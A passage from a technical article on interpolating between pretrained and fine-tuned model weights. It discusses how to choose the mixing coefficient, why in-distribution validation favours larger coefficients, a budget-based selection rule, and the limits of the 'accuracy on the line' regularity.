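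Another experiment by Singh and colleagues comes close to a controlled test of this explanation, because it used the same dataset and coefficient as the CLIP failure. MSN is an image model that learned from ImageNet without labels, so it has no zero-shot classifier. They instead used the frozen MSN model with a newly trained last layer as the α = 0 endpoint, which is much better than chance at finding tumours. With the full training set, an even mix scored about 92.8% on the shifted tissue images, against 87.6% for the fully fine-tuned model. However, the same procedure on iWildCam left the even mix 5.7 points below the fully fine-tuned model, so 0.5 is not always safe even with a trained last layer.

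### Language models and audio retrieval

Developers often want to add a skill to a language model without losing general ability, and the two goals can call for different values of α. In *MemSFT*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B with LoRA on 500,000 biology examples, many of them about DNA, RNA or protein sequences. The model's average biology score rose from 6.6 to 32.1, but its average on five general benchmarks fell from 83.2 to 73.6, mostly because its score on an instruction-following test dropped from 85.7 to 44.0. The researchers then scaled the LoRA update by different fractions, which is the same as varying α. They found that intermediate fractions gave a reasonable balance between the two averages, but none came close to their own method, which adds a separate memory model and leaves the original model's weights unchanged. That method scored 42.9 on biology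 and 83.6 on the general benchmarks.

Whether 0.5 is a good point on such a curve depends on what users ask. Suppose that a share p of requests concern biology, and that a point on either scale is worth the same. The fine-tuned model then beats the original when

25.4·p > 9.6·(1 − p),

or when p is above about 27%. At 5%, the original model wins easily. A developer who can estimate p has some domain knowledge, and should use it instead of the default.

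Jain and colleagues mixed checkpoints from different continual-learning methods and measured how often the first text that the model retrieved for a sound was correct. In one pair, the checkpoints scored 29.0% and 23.8% on their own, and the even mix scored 22.7%, worse than either. A single coefficient fitted by gradient descent reached 23.3%. That gain of only 0.6 points doesn't show that 0.5 is nearly optimal, because this is the fit that started at 0.5 and never left the loss ridge.

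For another pair, the even mix scored 27.4% on image-to-text retrieval, compared with 22.2% and 24.7% for its endpoints. None of these endpoints is a pretrained model in the usual sense, so these results are little help in estimating how often 0.5 fails for a model and one trained from it. But they show that a fitted coefficient near 0.5 is weak evidence for that value if the fit started at 0.5.

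### What the default assumes about the endpoints

The parabola also gives an estimate of the regret at 0.5:

regret(0.5) ≈ D²/(16h).

The default therefore loses little accuracy when the two endpoints are about equally accurate on the target distribution (small D) and when mixing them helps a lot (large h). For YTBB-Robust, D is −29.3 and h is 8.6, and the formula gives the measured regret of 6.3 points. The formula is often less accurate. It predicts 1.2 points for BASIC-L on the mean of the shifts, compared with a measured 1.6, and 2.1 for FMoW, compared with a measured 0.2. If the absolute value of D is larger than 4h, the peak lies outside the range from 0 to 1, and the parabola predicts that one of the endpoints is best.

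A pretrained model that is already competent at the task tends to meet both conditions. It has useful predictions to add, and its accuracy isn't too far below the fine-tuned model's. The default also assumes a fine-tuning run of ordinary length, because the halfway point between the two models depends on where the run ends.

### Half of which fine-tuning run?

The mixture is θ_pre + α·τ, where τ = θ_ft − θ_pre is the change that fine-tuning made to the weights, so α = 0.5 applies half of that run's change. If a second run moves the weights twice as far in the same direction, its mixture at α = 0.5 is identical to the first run's fully fine-tuned model. The best weights are the same for both runs, but the best α for the second run is half as large.

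The sweep of CLIP ViT-B/16 shows how this can reduce accuracy. If a shorter run ended exactly at the midpoint of that path, its accuracy would be 81.7% on ImageNet and 63.0% on the mean of the shifts. Applying the default to this run would produce the model at α = 0.25 on the original path, which scored 77.8% and 63.0%. The developer would lose 3.9 points on ImageNet and gain nothing under shift. The best coefficient for the mean of the shifts would be 0.8 for the shorter run, instead of 0.4.

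Real runs don't all follow one straight line. Wortsman and colleagues found that a lower learning rate, fewer passes through the data or early stopping produced models below the mixing curve. Still, these settings change the fine-tuned endpoint substantially. After ten passes through ImageNet, learning rates of 3·10⁻⁵ and 3·10⁻⁶ gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, but accuracies under shift differed by up to 8 points. If h stays at about 7 points, its value for ViT-B/16 on the mean of the shifts, an 8-point difference in D moves the parabola's peak by about 0.14. Two runs with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy could therefore need noticeably different coefficients.

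The learning rate may also explain part of the spread in the best α between pretrained models. Wortsman and colleagues used 3·10⁻⁵ for CLIP and a maximum of 5·10⁻⁶ for ALIGN and the ViT-H/14, and the best α under shift is higher for ALIGN and the ViT-H/14. But the models also differ in size and pretraining data, so this is only weak evidence.

The effect of a fixed fine-tuning recipe also varies with model size. In the biology experiments of Wang and colleagues, LoRA fine-tuning with the same examples and rank lowered the general average by 17.1 points for Qwen3-8B, 9.6 for Qwen3-14B and 3.7 for Qwen3-32B. The best α also depends on the amount of training data. When Wortsman and colleagues trained only the last layer of CLIP on 1 to 50 images per class, small values of α worked best with one image per class, and larger values worked better as the number of images grew.

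Some training code has already mixed in pretrained weights before the developer chooses α. Many developers save an exponential moving average, a running average of the weights during training:

μ_t = β·μ_{t−1} + (1 − β)·θ_t.

If the average starts from the pretrained weights, they make up a share β^T of it after T steps. With β = 0.9999, that share is 61% after 5,000 steps and 8% after 25,000. Wortsman and colleagues point out that this is the same as interpolating with a coefficient of 1 − β^T between the pretrained weights and a running average that excludes them. Applying α = 0.5 to the saved average halves that coefficient, so after 5,000 steps the mix would contain only about 20% fine-tuned weights instead of the intended 50%.

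### Warning signs in the data a developer already has

Evaluating on in-distribution validation data at α = 0, 0.5 and 1 is enough to catch the worst failures. The clearest reason not to use 0.5 is a pretrained model with accuracy near chance. As iWildCam shows, the pretrained model's accuracy should be compared with chance rather than with the fine-tuned model's accuracy. A developer who still wants to mix can first train a new last layer on the frozen pretrained model and use the result as the α = 0 endpoint.

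A large drop in score from the fine-tuned model to the even mix is another reason not to use the default. This also covers cases such as the object detector that fell from 80.7 to 66.6 on its fine-tuning task. The table compares D with 4h on in-distribution data, with scores in per cent.

| In-distribution data | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | D | 4h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 15.1 | 55.8 | 52.1 | 37.0 | 88.8 |
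| FMoW | 28.0 | 73.0 | 73.3 | 45.3 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet, CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.3 | 81.7 | 81.3 | 13.0 | 27.6 |
| ImageNet, ViT-H/14 (JFT) | 72.9 | 82.9 | 85.4 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| Camelyon17, CLIP | 50.5 | 75.7 | 99.5 | 49.0 | 2.8 |

FMoW and Camelyon17 have almost the same gap between the endpoints, D, but differ at the midpoint. The even mix keeps nearly all of the fine-tuned model's accuracy on FMoW, while on Camelyon17 it scores barely more than the average of the two endpoints. Of the other four, the ViT-H/14 is closest to the limit and also loses the most from the default on its own fine-tuning task.

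The training record can show, before any evaluation, that a coefficient of 0.5 may not be comparable with the 0.5 in the CLIP experiments. This is the case if the learning rate was unusually high, the run was very long or very short, or the saved weights are a moving average that started from the pretrained weights.

BASIC-L would have passed all of these checks. Its even mix (α = 0.5) had the highest ImageNet accuracy on the path, 87.9%, but was less accurate under shift than the pretrained model. The only warning sign was its small gain from fine-tuning, 1.9 points on ImageNet, compared with 4.8 to 13.0 for the other five models. When fine-tuning has gained so little, a smaller α loses little accuracy on the fine-tuning distribution. At α = 0.15, BASIC-L was 0.6 points less accurate on ImageNet than at 0.5, but 1.6 points more accurate on average across the shifts.

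## Selecting on in-distribution validation data

Validation scores at α = 0, 0.5 and 1 are enough to detect a default α that fails badly. With scores at a few more values, a developer can use them to choose α instead of relying on the default. The simplest method is to choose the α in the sweep that scores highest on in-distribution validation data.

Researchers still routinely choose the coefficient using in-distribution validation data. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one with the best in-distribution validation performance. The method in *RoFt-Mol* (2025), for models of molecules, gives every layer its own α and adjusts these values by gradient descent on the validation loss. In *DEM*, Ram, Rawal and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model separately on five instruction datasets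 and added the five weight changes to the pretrained model, each with its own coefficient. They searched a grid for the combination with the lowest average validation loss on the same five datasets, and settled on 0.25 for each. The merged model scored 50.7 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge outside the five datasets, compared with 47.8 for a model trained on a mixture of all five. This doesn't show that 0.25 was the best choice for MMLU.

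The procedure takes little compute, and it catches fine-tuning that has failed. *Losing the name before the box* describes one set of detectors fine-tuned on 185 everyday photographs in 20 classes that the pretrained model already knew. The pretrained model scored 74.2 on the validation images and the fine-tuned models averaged 55.3, so a sweep on those images would have led the developer away from the fine-tuned end. But one of the fine-tuned models scored 99.2 on its own training images, and a sweep on those would have favored the fine-tuned end. The validation set must therefore contain only images that fine-tuning never used.

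### The lean towards the fine-tuned model

Selecting α on in-distribution validation data becomes a problem when fine-tuning has worked. Wortsman and colleagues' published sweeps for CLIP show what a developer would lose by choosing the α with the best ImageNet accuracy. Where several values of α tie, the table gives the range.

| CLIP model and layers changed | α with the best ImageNet accuracy | Mean of the five shifts at that α | Best mean of the shifts | Regret |
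|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, all layers | 0.65–0.75 | 61.4–59.8 | 63.5 | 2.1–3.7 |
| ViT-B/16, last layer | 0.90 | 58.3 | 61.1 | 2.8 |
| ViT-L/14, all layers | 0.60–0.70 | 76.0–74.9 | 77.4 | 1.4–2.5 |
| ViT-L/14, last layer | 0.80–0.95 | 74.8–73.3 | 75.9 | 1.1–2.6 |

On all four paths, selecting α on in-distribution validation data is worse than using 0.5 without looking at any data, which had a regret of at most 0.5 points on the same average. It is still much better than not mixing. For ViT-B/16 with all layers changed, the selected model recovers 6.0 to 7.6 of the 9.7 points that separate the fine-tuned model from the best mixture. But despite this average gain, the model at α = 0.70 scores 2.4 points below the pretrained model on both ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, so the developer would have done better on those two shifts by skipping fine-tuning.

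The parabola from the sweep section, which peaks at 1/2 + D/(8h), explains why in-distribution validation data favors a larger coefficient than shifted data does. D is the change in accuracy from fine-tuning. On in-distribution data it is nearly always positive, because fine-tuning is meant to raise that accuracy, so the validation peak lies above 0.5. Under shift, D is usually smaller and often negative. For ViT-B/16, D/(8h) is 0.24 on ImageNet and -0.08 on the mean of the shifts, so the two peaks are about 0.3 apart.

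*DaWin* (Oh et al., 2024) measured the same loss on a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/32. Choosing α by grid search on in-distribution validation data gave an average of 51.0% on the five shifts. Searching separately on each shifted test set, using its labels, raised the average to 55.0%. The pretrained model alone averaged 48.5%, so the α chosen on in-distribution data gained only 2.5 of the 6.5 points that mixing could have added.

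Part of that four-point gap exists because the oracle could use five coefficients instead of one. On ViT-B/16, giving each shift its own best α raises the average from 63.5% to 63.9%, so this advantage probably accounts for about half a point. The regret for ViT-B/16, measured as in the ViT-B/32 experiment, is 2.5 to 4.1 points. The two results agree well, given that they come from different checkpoints and research groups. Oh and colleagues used their result to argue for setting the coefficient from unlabelled inputs after release.

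A more elaborate search doesn't remove the bias towards the validation distribution. In *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging*, Buades and Lisani (2026) started from a pretrained CLIP ViT-B/32 and two fine-tuned versions of it. Their search averages the fine-tuned models and moves each candidate towards or away from the pretrained weights whenever the move raises validation accuracy. With ImageNet validation data, the search chose a model that averaged 47.5% on three distribution shifts, barely above the pretrained model's 47.2%. Model Stock, a fixed formula that sets the mix from the weights alone, averaged 48.9% with the same three checkpoints. It also scored slightly higher on ImageNet, at 79.7% against 79.5%. The search had therefore not found the best ImageNet mixture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bias.

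Developers usually tune other settings besides α on validation data, and those choices can also favour the fine-tuning distribution. When Wortsman and colleagues raised the learning rate from 10⁻⁷ to 3·10⁻⁵, ImageNet accuracy rose by 5 points and accuracy under distribution shift fell by 8. Someone who picks both the training run and α by validation score favours the fine-tuning distribution twice. Mixing can undo most of the damage from an aggressive fine-tuning run, but only if the developer is willing to use a small α.

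### Differences too small for a validation set to show

A validation score is an average over a sample. For an accuracy p measured on n images, its standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

At an accuracy of 82.6%, the standard error is 1.2 points with 1,000 validation images and 0.5 points with 5,000. Buades and Lisani held out about 2% of ImageNet's training images, or roughly 25,600, which reduces the standard error to 0.24 points.

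Comparisons between two values of α are more precise, because only the images that exactly one of the two mixtures gets right affect the difference. If those make up a share d of the validation set, the standard error of the difference is about

√(d/n).

The table below assumes d = 4% for every pair of mixtures. That figure is a guess, and neighbouring mixtures actually disagree less than distant ones. The third column lists the values of α for which ViT-B/16's ImageNet accuracy is within two standard errors of the best.

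| Validation images | Two standard errors, in points | α values that can't be told from the best | Mean of the shifts, from the lowest of these α to the highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.26 | 0.50–0.95 | 63.0 to 55.3 |
| 5,000 | 0.57 | 0.55–0.90 | 62.6 to 56.6 |
| 25,600 | 0.25 | 0.60–0.80 | 61.9 to 58.9 |
| 50,000 | 0.18 | 0.65–0.80 | 61.4 to 58.9 |

With 1,000 validation images, chance could determine whether the selected mixture averages 63.0% or 55.3% under shift. Validation sets can be much smaller, as in the detector study, which had 62 images for each task.

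In every row, the lowest α performs best under shift. So if a developer expects some shift and can't tell a group of candidates apart by their validation scores, the smallest α in the group is a better choice than the one with the highest score.

### Why more validation data don't help

Adding validation images only reduces the noise in the choice of α. As the validation set grows, the chosen α for ViT-B/16 settles between 0.65 and 0.75, where the regret is 2.1 to 3.7 points. With unlimited ImageNet images, the chosen α would be exactly the best one for ImageNet, but it still would not be the best one for the shifted data.

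Any rule that uses only ImageNet scores must give the same α for ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-R, although their best values of α are far apart. Using those scores differently cannot solve this problem without a further assumption.

*Losing the name before the box* gives a starker example, comparing two YOLOX detectors for car parts and damage that both scored 18.16 mAP in validation on the fine-tuning task. (Mean average precision, or mAP, measures how well a detector finds objects and names them correctly, on a scale from 0 to 100.) One detector was anchored during training, with its weights held close to their pretrained values. The other was a point on the interpolation path, read off the sweep at the same mAP. The interpolated detector covered 72.50% of objects outside the task's 22 classes, and the anchored one covered 61.13%, under a stricter standard for box accuracy than the one used for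 the earlier coverage figures.

A larger validation set for car damage couldn't have revealed the difference, because it would still contain no labelled objects from outside the 22 classes. This was the largest such gap the researchers found, and typical gaps are smaller. The two detectors were also trained differently, so the gap is not due to α alone. However, two values of α on a single path can also have the same validation score.

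Among repeated runs of one training recipe, the differences were smaller but no more helpful. Five runs spanned 1.54 points of mAP and 2.25 points of coverage, and the run with the highest mAP had the lowest coverage. The researchers also tried using validation mAP to choose among 110 runs that differed in random seed and number of trained layers. For YOLOX, the higher-scoring of two candidates had better coverage in only 12 to 21% of pairs, far below the 50% expected by chance. For a second detector, RF-DETR, the score was close to useless. Training more layers of YOLOX raised mAP and lowered coverage, much as raising α does, so choosing the highest mAP meant choosing the most heavily fine-tuned model.

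### The budget rule

The flat top of the validation curve offers a way out, because a small reduction in α costs almost nothing there. If the target's peak is at a lower α, its accuracy is already rising as α falls. The first step down is therefore very cheap for what it buys, and the budget rule takes that step deliberately:

1. Run the sweep on validation data and note the best score, M.
2. State a budget b, the number of points below M that the product can afford to lose on data like the fine-tuning data.
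3. Choose the smallest α whose score is at least M − b.

In symbols,

α_b = min{α : A_val(α) ≥ M − b}.

For ViT-B/16, the best ImageNet accuracy is 82.6%, so a budget of one point sets the threshold at 81.6%. The mixture at α = 0.45 scores 81.2%, which is below the threshold, and the one at 0.50 scores 81.7%, so the rule selects 0.50. That mixture averages 63.0% on the five shifts. For ViT-L/14, the best accuracy is 87.1% and the threshold is 86.1%. The mixture at 0.35 scores 85.7% and the one at 0.40 scores 86.2%, so the rule selects 0.40, and that mixture averages 77.3% on the shifts. The next table repeats the calculation for budgets of half a point and two points. With a budget of zero, the rule is the same as the plain procedure with ties going to the smaller α.

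| Budget, in points | ViT-B/16: α | ImageNet | Mean of the shifts | Regret | ViT-L/14: α | ImageNet | Mean of the shifts | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 82.6 | 61.4 | 2.1 | 0.60 | 87.1 | 76.0 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 82.1 | 62.6 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 86.6 | 77.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 81.7 | 63.0 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 86.2 | 77.3 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 81.2 | 63.3 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 85.1 | 77.3 | 0.1 |

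The first half point does most of the work. It raises the mean of the shifts by 1.2 points for both models, and the next half point adds only 0.4 and 0.1. The parabola shows why the returns shrink. Validation accuracy falls 4h·(α − α*)² below its peak, so the rule gives approximately

α_b ≈ α* − √(b/(4h)),

and four times the budget moves α only twice as far. A large enough budget also overshoots the target's own peak. With five points, the rule gives α = 0.25 for ViT-B/16, which averages 63.0% on the shifts, no better than the one-point choice, and costs 4.8 points on ImageNet. For ViT-L/14, it gives 0.20 and 76.7%, worse than the half-point choice.

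On these CLIP models, the rule has no clear advantage over the default of 0.5. A one-point budget gives exactly 0.5 for ViT-B/16. When only the last layer changed, it gives 0.60 for both models, with regrets of 0.6 and 0.2 points under shift, slightly more than at 0.5. The rule is useful because it adjusts when the default is a poor choice. For BASIC-L, where the default does worst among the ImageNet models, a one-point budget would give 0.15 or less, at or near the peak for shifted data.

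The rule can also select a coefficient above 0.5. For the ViT-H/14 pretrained on JFT, a parabola through the ImageNet scores gives a coefficient of about 0.65 under a one-point budget, which is within the range that performed best under distribution shift. On the tissue images of Camelyon17, the even mix scored far below the fine-tuned model, so any reasonable budget rules out 0.5.

### Does the chosen value carry over between detectors?

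The detector researchers chose α for each of their six cases (three detectors, each fine-tuned on two tasks) using the other five. In each search, they maximised the average gain in coverage while keeping the average loss to at most one point of mAP. Their coefficient is the pretrained model's share, so the values here are one minus the published ones.

All six searches gave an α between 0.73 and 0.75, and exactly 0.75 when restricted to values the researchers had measured. Coverage on the case left out of the search rose every time, and the gain was within 0.25 points of the best possible in hindsight under the same budget.

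The chosen α depends on the budget. The average α over the six searches was 0.85 with a budget of a quarter of a point and 0.64 with a budget of five points. At four of the five budgets tested, the six searches agreed to within 0.05. *Losing the name before the box* therefore recommends the selection rule rather than the number 0.75, and recommends that readers with a different budget look up the value for that budget.

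The agreement is largely due to the shape of the curves. In each case, mAP stays nearly level from α = 1 down to about 0.75 and then drops steeply, as in the YOLOX and RF-DETR sweeps described earlier. Because the drop is so steep, a larger budget changes the chosen α very little. For YOLOX, straight-line interpolation along the curve gives an α of about 0.75 for a one-point budget and 0.67 for a five-point budget. The same change in budget moved the choice for CLIP ViT-B/16 from 0.50 to 0.25.

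These searches used coverage, which most developers can't measure. They can still limit the loss in in-distribution accuracy, which needs only validation data. Whether that is enough depends on the target. If performance on the target keeps rising all the way to the pretrained end, the best α under the limit is the smallest one allowed, and the budget rule finds it without further measurement. Coverage probably comes close to this pattern, because every pretrained detector had more of it than its fine-tuned descendants. In the CLIP experiments, however, accuracy under shift peaks in the middle of the path, so a generous limit can move α past the peak and lower that accuracy.

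A developer without a coverage measure also can't tell whether there is a benefit or how large it is. There is little reason to expect 0.75 to suit other kinds of model, because it comes from detectors fine-tuned on 185 images. Even for the six cases, the one-point limit held only on average. At α = 0.75, four of them lost less than a point of mAP, and the other two lost up to 2.47 points. Choosing α from one's own validation curve avoids that problem but requires a sweep over α.

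Sometimes the missing measure is easy to get. COCO, a public collection of labelled scenes, contains objects outside most narrow vocabularies, and measuring coverage on it takes one extra evaluation pass. *Infusing fine-grained visual knowledge to Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a similar remedy for image retrieval. To set the strength of penalties that hold a model near its pretrained state, it scores each setting on the average of an in-domain and an out-of-domain validation set. According to the paper, in-domain validation alone selects models that have lost most of their ability to generalise.

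### Setting the budget

The budget is a known price for an unknown benefit. An estimate of how much shifted data the product will receive helps to set it. Suppose that a share s of inputs are shifted and the rest resemble the fine-tuning data. A step down in α then pays when

s·(accuracy gained on shifted data) > (1 − s)·(accuracy lost on in-distribution data).

For ViT-B/16, the published sweep gives both sides:

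| Step in α | Lost on ImageNet, in points | Gained on the mean of the shifts, in points | Pays if the shifted share is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 to 0.55 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 29% |
| 0.55 to 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 50% |
| 0.50 to 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 63% |
| 0.45 to 0.40 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 78% |

A developer without shifted data can't fill in the third column, but the pattern should be common wherever target accuracy peaks at a lower α than validation accuracy. As α falls toward the target's peak, the validation curve gets steeper and the target's curve gets flatter, so each step loses more validation accuracy for a smaller gain on the target. For models that behave like CLIP, giving up between half a point and one point of validation accuracy seems a reasonable starting range. Giving up more makes sense only if the developer expects mostly shifted inputs.

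The budget also has to be large enough to measure. Noise affects the rule less than the plain procedure, because the rule looks for where a sloping curve crosses a threshold instead of for the top of a flat curve. Around α = 0.50, the ImageNet accuracy of ViT-B/16 changes by about 0.9 points for each 0.1 of α. With 5,000 validation images and the same 4% disagreement as before, the standard error of a difference is 0.28 points, which shifts the crossing by only about 0.03 in α. With 1,000 images, the shift is a still tolerable 0.07. M is the largest of many noisy scores, so it comes out slightly too high, which makes the rule a little stricter than the stated budget. With 62 images, a one-point budget is probably well inside the noise, and holding back more labelled data would help more than a finer grid.

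Some teams may prefer to require that the released model do at least as well as the fine-tuned model on validation data. For the two CLIP models with all layers changed, this gives the same α as the one-point budget, 0.50 and 0.40, because the best mixtures beat the fine-tuned models by 1.3 and 0.9 points. The requirement is much stricter when mixing improves in-distribution accuracy only slightly. With only the last layer of ViT-B/16 changed, it gives α = 0.85. That mixture averages 58.8% under shift, compared with 60.5% for the one chosen with the one-point budget.

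The budget for lost accuracy should be smaller than the total gain from fine-tuning. BASIC-L's best mixture was only about 2.3 points ahead of the pretrained model on ImageNet, so a budget of 2.5 points would select the pretrained model. That might be the right decision for some products, but it should be made deliberately.

### When a smaller α is the wrong direction

The budget rule assumes that the best mix for the target has more of the pretrained model than the best mix for the validation data. This assumption fails when the target closely resembles the fine-tuning data, but the loss is small. On ImageNetV2, for example, the best α is 0.70. A one-point budget gives an α of 0.50, which loses 0.4 points, and a five-point budget gives 0.25, which loses 3.3.

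The loss can be larger when the pretrained model is also poor on the target and fine-tuning helps there at least as much as on the validation data. In an invented example, fine-tuning raises target accuracy by 20 points, and the even mix scores 7 points above the straight line between the endpoints. The parabola then peaks at α = 0.86. A developer who accepts a one-point drop in validation accuracy to use α = 0.50 would score 3.6 points below that peak on this target, having guarded against a shift that did not occur.

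A low validation score for the pretrained model only weakly predicts this problem, as the results on the wildlife and satellite images showed. When the pretrained model performs close to chance, as on the tissue images, validation accuracy falls so steeply as α increases that the rule still gives a coefficient near the fine-tuned end.

The problem is harder to notice when the pretrained model does well on the validation data but badly on what users send. Suppose that most of the validation photographs show daylight scenes, which the pretrained model already handles, and that the model learned nearly all of its ability to handle night scenes from a few examples in the fine-tuning set. The validation average would barely fall if that ability were lost, so the rule would choose a small α even if people mainly use the product at night. Splitting the validation set into groups and applying the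 budget to each one gives some protection. This is worth doing even without a suspected shift, because a one-point drop in average accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes could mean a small loss on every class or a total loss on ten of them.

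## What accuracy on the line can and cannot tell you

Choosing α by in-distribution accuracy would be safe if accuracy on shifted data always rose and fell with it. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) documents on a large scale that, across separately trained models, the two often move together so closely that one predicts the other. This does not by itself justify choosing α on validation data alone, because the models in a sweep over α are not trained separately.

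### The line and its formula

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to convolutional networks and vision transformers. They trained each model on data from one distribution, scored it on held-out data from that distribution and on a shifted test set, and plotted one accuracy against the other. The table gives some of the straight-line fits. R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit.

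| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new collection | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, with images from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, pretrained models | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
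| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10.2 and several other shifts, changing a model's size, regularisation, training time or number of training images moved the model along the line but not off it.

The fit is this good only after a change of scale called the probit transform. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The transform is its inverse, Φ⁻¹, and the regularity is

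Φ⁻¹(A_shift) ≈ m·Φ⁻¹(A_in) + k,

where A_in and A_shift are a model's in-distribution and shifted accuracies, and the slope m and intercept k are the same for every model. Suppose that m is 0.7 and k is 0. An in-distribution accuracy of 80% has a probit of 0.84. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 0.59, which converts back to a shifted accuracy of 72.2%. In the same way, 90% gives 81.5% and 99% gives 94.8%. Without the transform, these points lie on a curve. The ten points from 80% to 90% bring 9.3 points under shift, and the nine from 90% to 99% bring 13.3.

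### A model in which the line is provable

Miller and colleagues also describe a simple setting that produces such a line. It has two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Inputs from class y scatter around the point y·μ, with normal noise of standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions. The shift multiplies μ by a, adds a displacement of length b in a random direction Δ, and multiplies the noise by c.

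A linear classifier with weights w then has the in-distribution accuracy

A_in = Φ(w·μ / (σ‖w‖)),

and its probit on shifted data is

(a/c)·Φ⁻¹(A_in) + (b/(cσ))·(w·Δ/‖w‖).

The first term is a straight line with slope a/c. The second depends on how closely the classifier's direction matches that of the random displacement. In high dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so this term shrinks as 1/√d. Classifiers with quite different weights therefore fall close to the same line.

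The result requires that the shift scale the noise without changing its shape, and that the classifier be independent of Δ. Miller and colleagues point out that pretraining on other data can break the second condition, because those data may contain information about the shift. A pretrained model could then lie above the line. This matters for weight interpolation because every mixture with α below 1 contains some of the pretrained weights.

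### From the line to a choice of α

Even if shifted accuracy rises with in-distribution accuracy, the α with the best validation score may not be the best under shift. The line came mostly from models trained only on the reference data (ImageNet, for example), and a mixture is partly a model that was never fine-tuned on that data. In tests by Miller and colleagues, networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned stayed on the usual line for CIFAR-10.2 and FMoW but not for iWildCam. Pretrained models used without fine-tuning were off the line even on CIFAR-10.2.

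Wortsman and colleagues measure this departure by effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on shifted data minus the accuracy that the line predicts from its in-distribution score. On the plot, it is the model's height above the line.

ImageNetV2 gives a rough example. Fine-tuning raised CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy on ImageNet by 13.0 points. On the trend that Recht and colleagues found, which has a slope of about 1.1, this would bring a gain of about 14.3 points on ImageNetV2. The actual gain was 9.0 points, so fine-tuning reduced effective robustness by about 5 points. Interpolation is useful because it can keep much of the effective robustness that fine-tuning alone loses, while still improving in-distribution accuracy. Assuming that the mixtures lie on the line rules out this benefit.

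Two mixtures with equal in-distribution accuracy show the problem without any need to fit a line. The line gives both the same predicted accuracy under shift, so any difference between them is a difference in effective robustness. The published sweeps contain such a pair for each CLIP model, with accuracies in per cent:

| Test set | ViT-B/16, α = 0.50 | ViT-B/16, α = 0.95 | ViT-L/14, α = 0.40 | ViT-L/14, α = 1 |
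|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.7 | 81.7 | 86.2 | 86.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 72.8 | 71.5 | 79.2 | 76.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 78.7 | 67.7 | 89.9 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 53.9 | 47.6 | 65.0 | 57.9 |
| ObjectNet | 57.3 | 50.7 | 71.9 | 63.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 52.2 | 38.8 | 80.7 | 65.4 |
| Mean of the five shifts | 63.0 | 55.3 | 77.3 | 68.6 |

The mean differs by 7.7 points for the smaller model and 8.7 for the larger one. On ImageNet-A, the larger model's two versions differ by 15.3 points. No function of ImageNet accuracy alone could predict these gaps.

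FMoW has a similar pair of models, even though its line is one of the cleanest in the first table. The even mix and the fine-tuned CLIP model were only 0.3 points apart on in-distribution satellite images, but the even mix was 3.5 points ahead in the worst shifted region.

A short calculation shows why the line is least useful just where a developer would want it. The calculation is an inference from the definition of effective robustness, not a result from either paper. Let β be the curve that converts in-distribution accuracy into predicted shifted accuracy, and let ρ(α) be the mixture's effective robustness. Then

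A_shift(α) = β(A_in(α)) + ρ(α),

and the slope of shifted accuracy along the path is

A_shift′(α) = β′(A_in(α))·A_in′(α) + ρ′(α).

At the α with the best validation score, A_in′ is zero and the first term vanishes, so whether a smaller or larger α would do better under shift depends entirely on ρ′, which we can't estimate from in-distribution data. For the CLIP models, ρ falls as α rises around this α, so accuracy under shift peaks at a smaller α.

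### Shifts that have no line, or a line that slopes down

The regularity also has exceptions among ordinary trained models. On the tissue images of Camelyon17, Miller and colleagues found that models with about 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from 50%, which is chance, to 95% on images from a new hospital. Averaging ten training runs per model did not remove the spread. When Gaussian noise was added to CIFAR-10 images, the linear fit between accuracy on the original and noisy images had an R² of only 0.44. Giving the noise the same covariance as the images raised R² to 0.93, consistent with their theoretical model.

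A downward slope is possible when a feature helps on one distribution and misleads on the other. If cows mostly stand on grass in the training photographs and on sand in the shifted ones, a model that relies on the background gains accuracy on the training distribution and loses it on the shifted one. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found a downward slope on Camelyon17 in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten pretrained networks that differed only in their random seed, froze them, and trained a new last layer on each for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, longer training slightly raised in-distribution accuracy and lowered accuracy at the new hospital.

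The pattern disappeared when Teney and colleagues plotted only the models with ten passes and pooled all ten networks. Pooling can therefore hide a trade-off that exists within each network. A sweep over α follows one pretrained model and one descendant, so it is closer to the plot for a single network than to the pooled plot. Teney and colleagues also found inverse relations of varying strength on four of five other datasets, and they warn that selecting models on in-distribution performance will miss the best ones in such cases.

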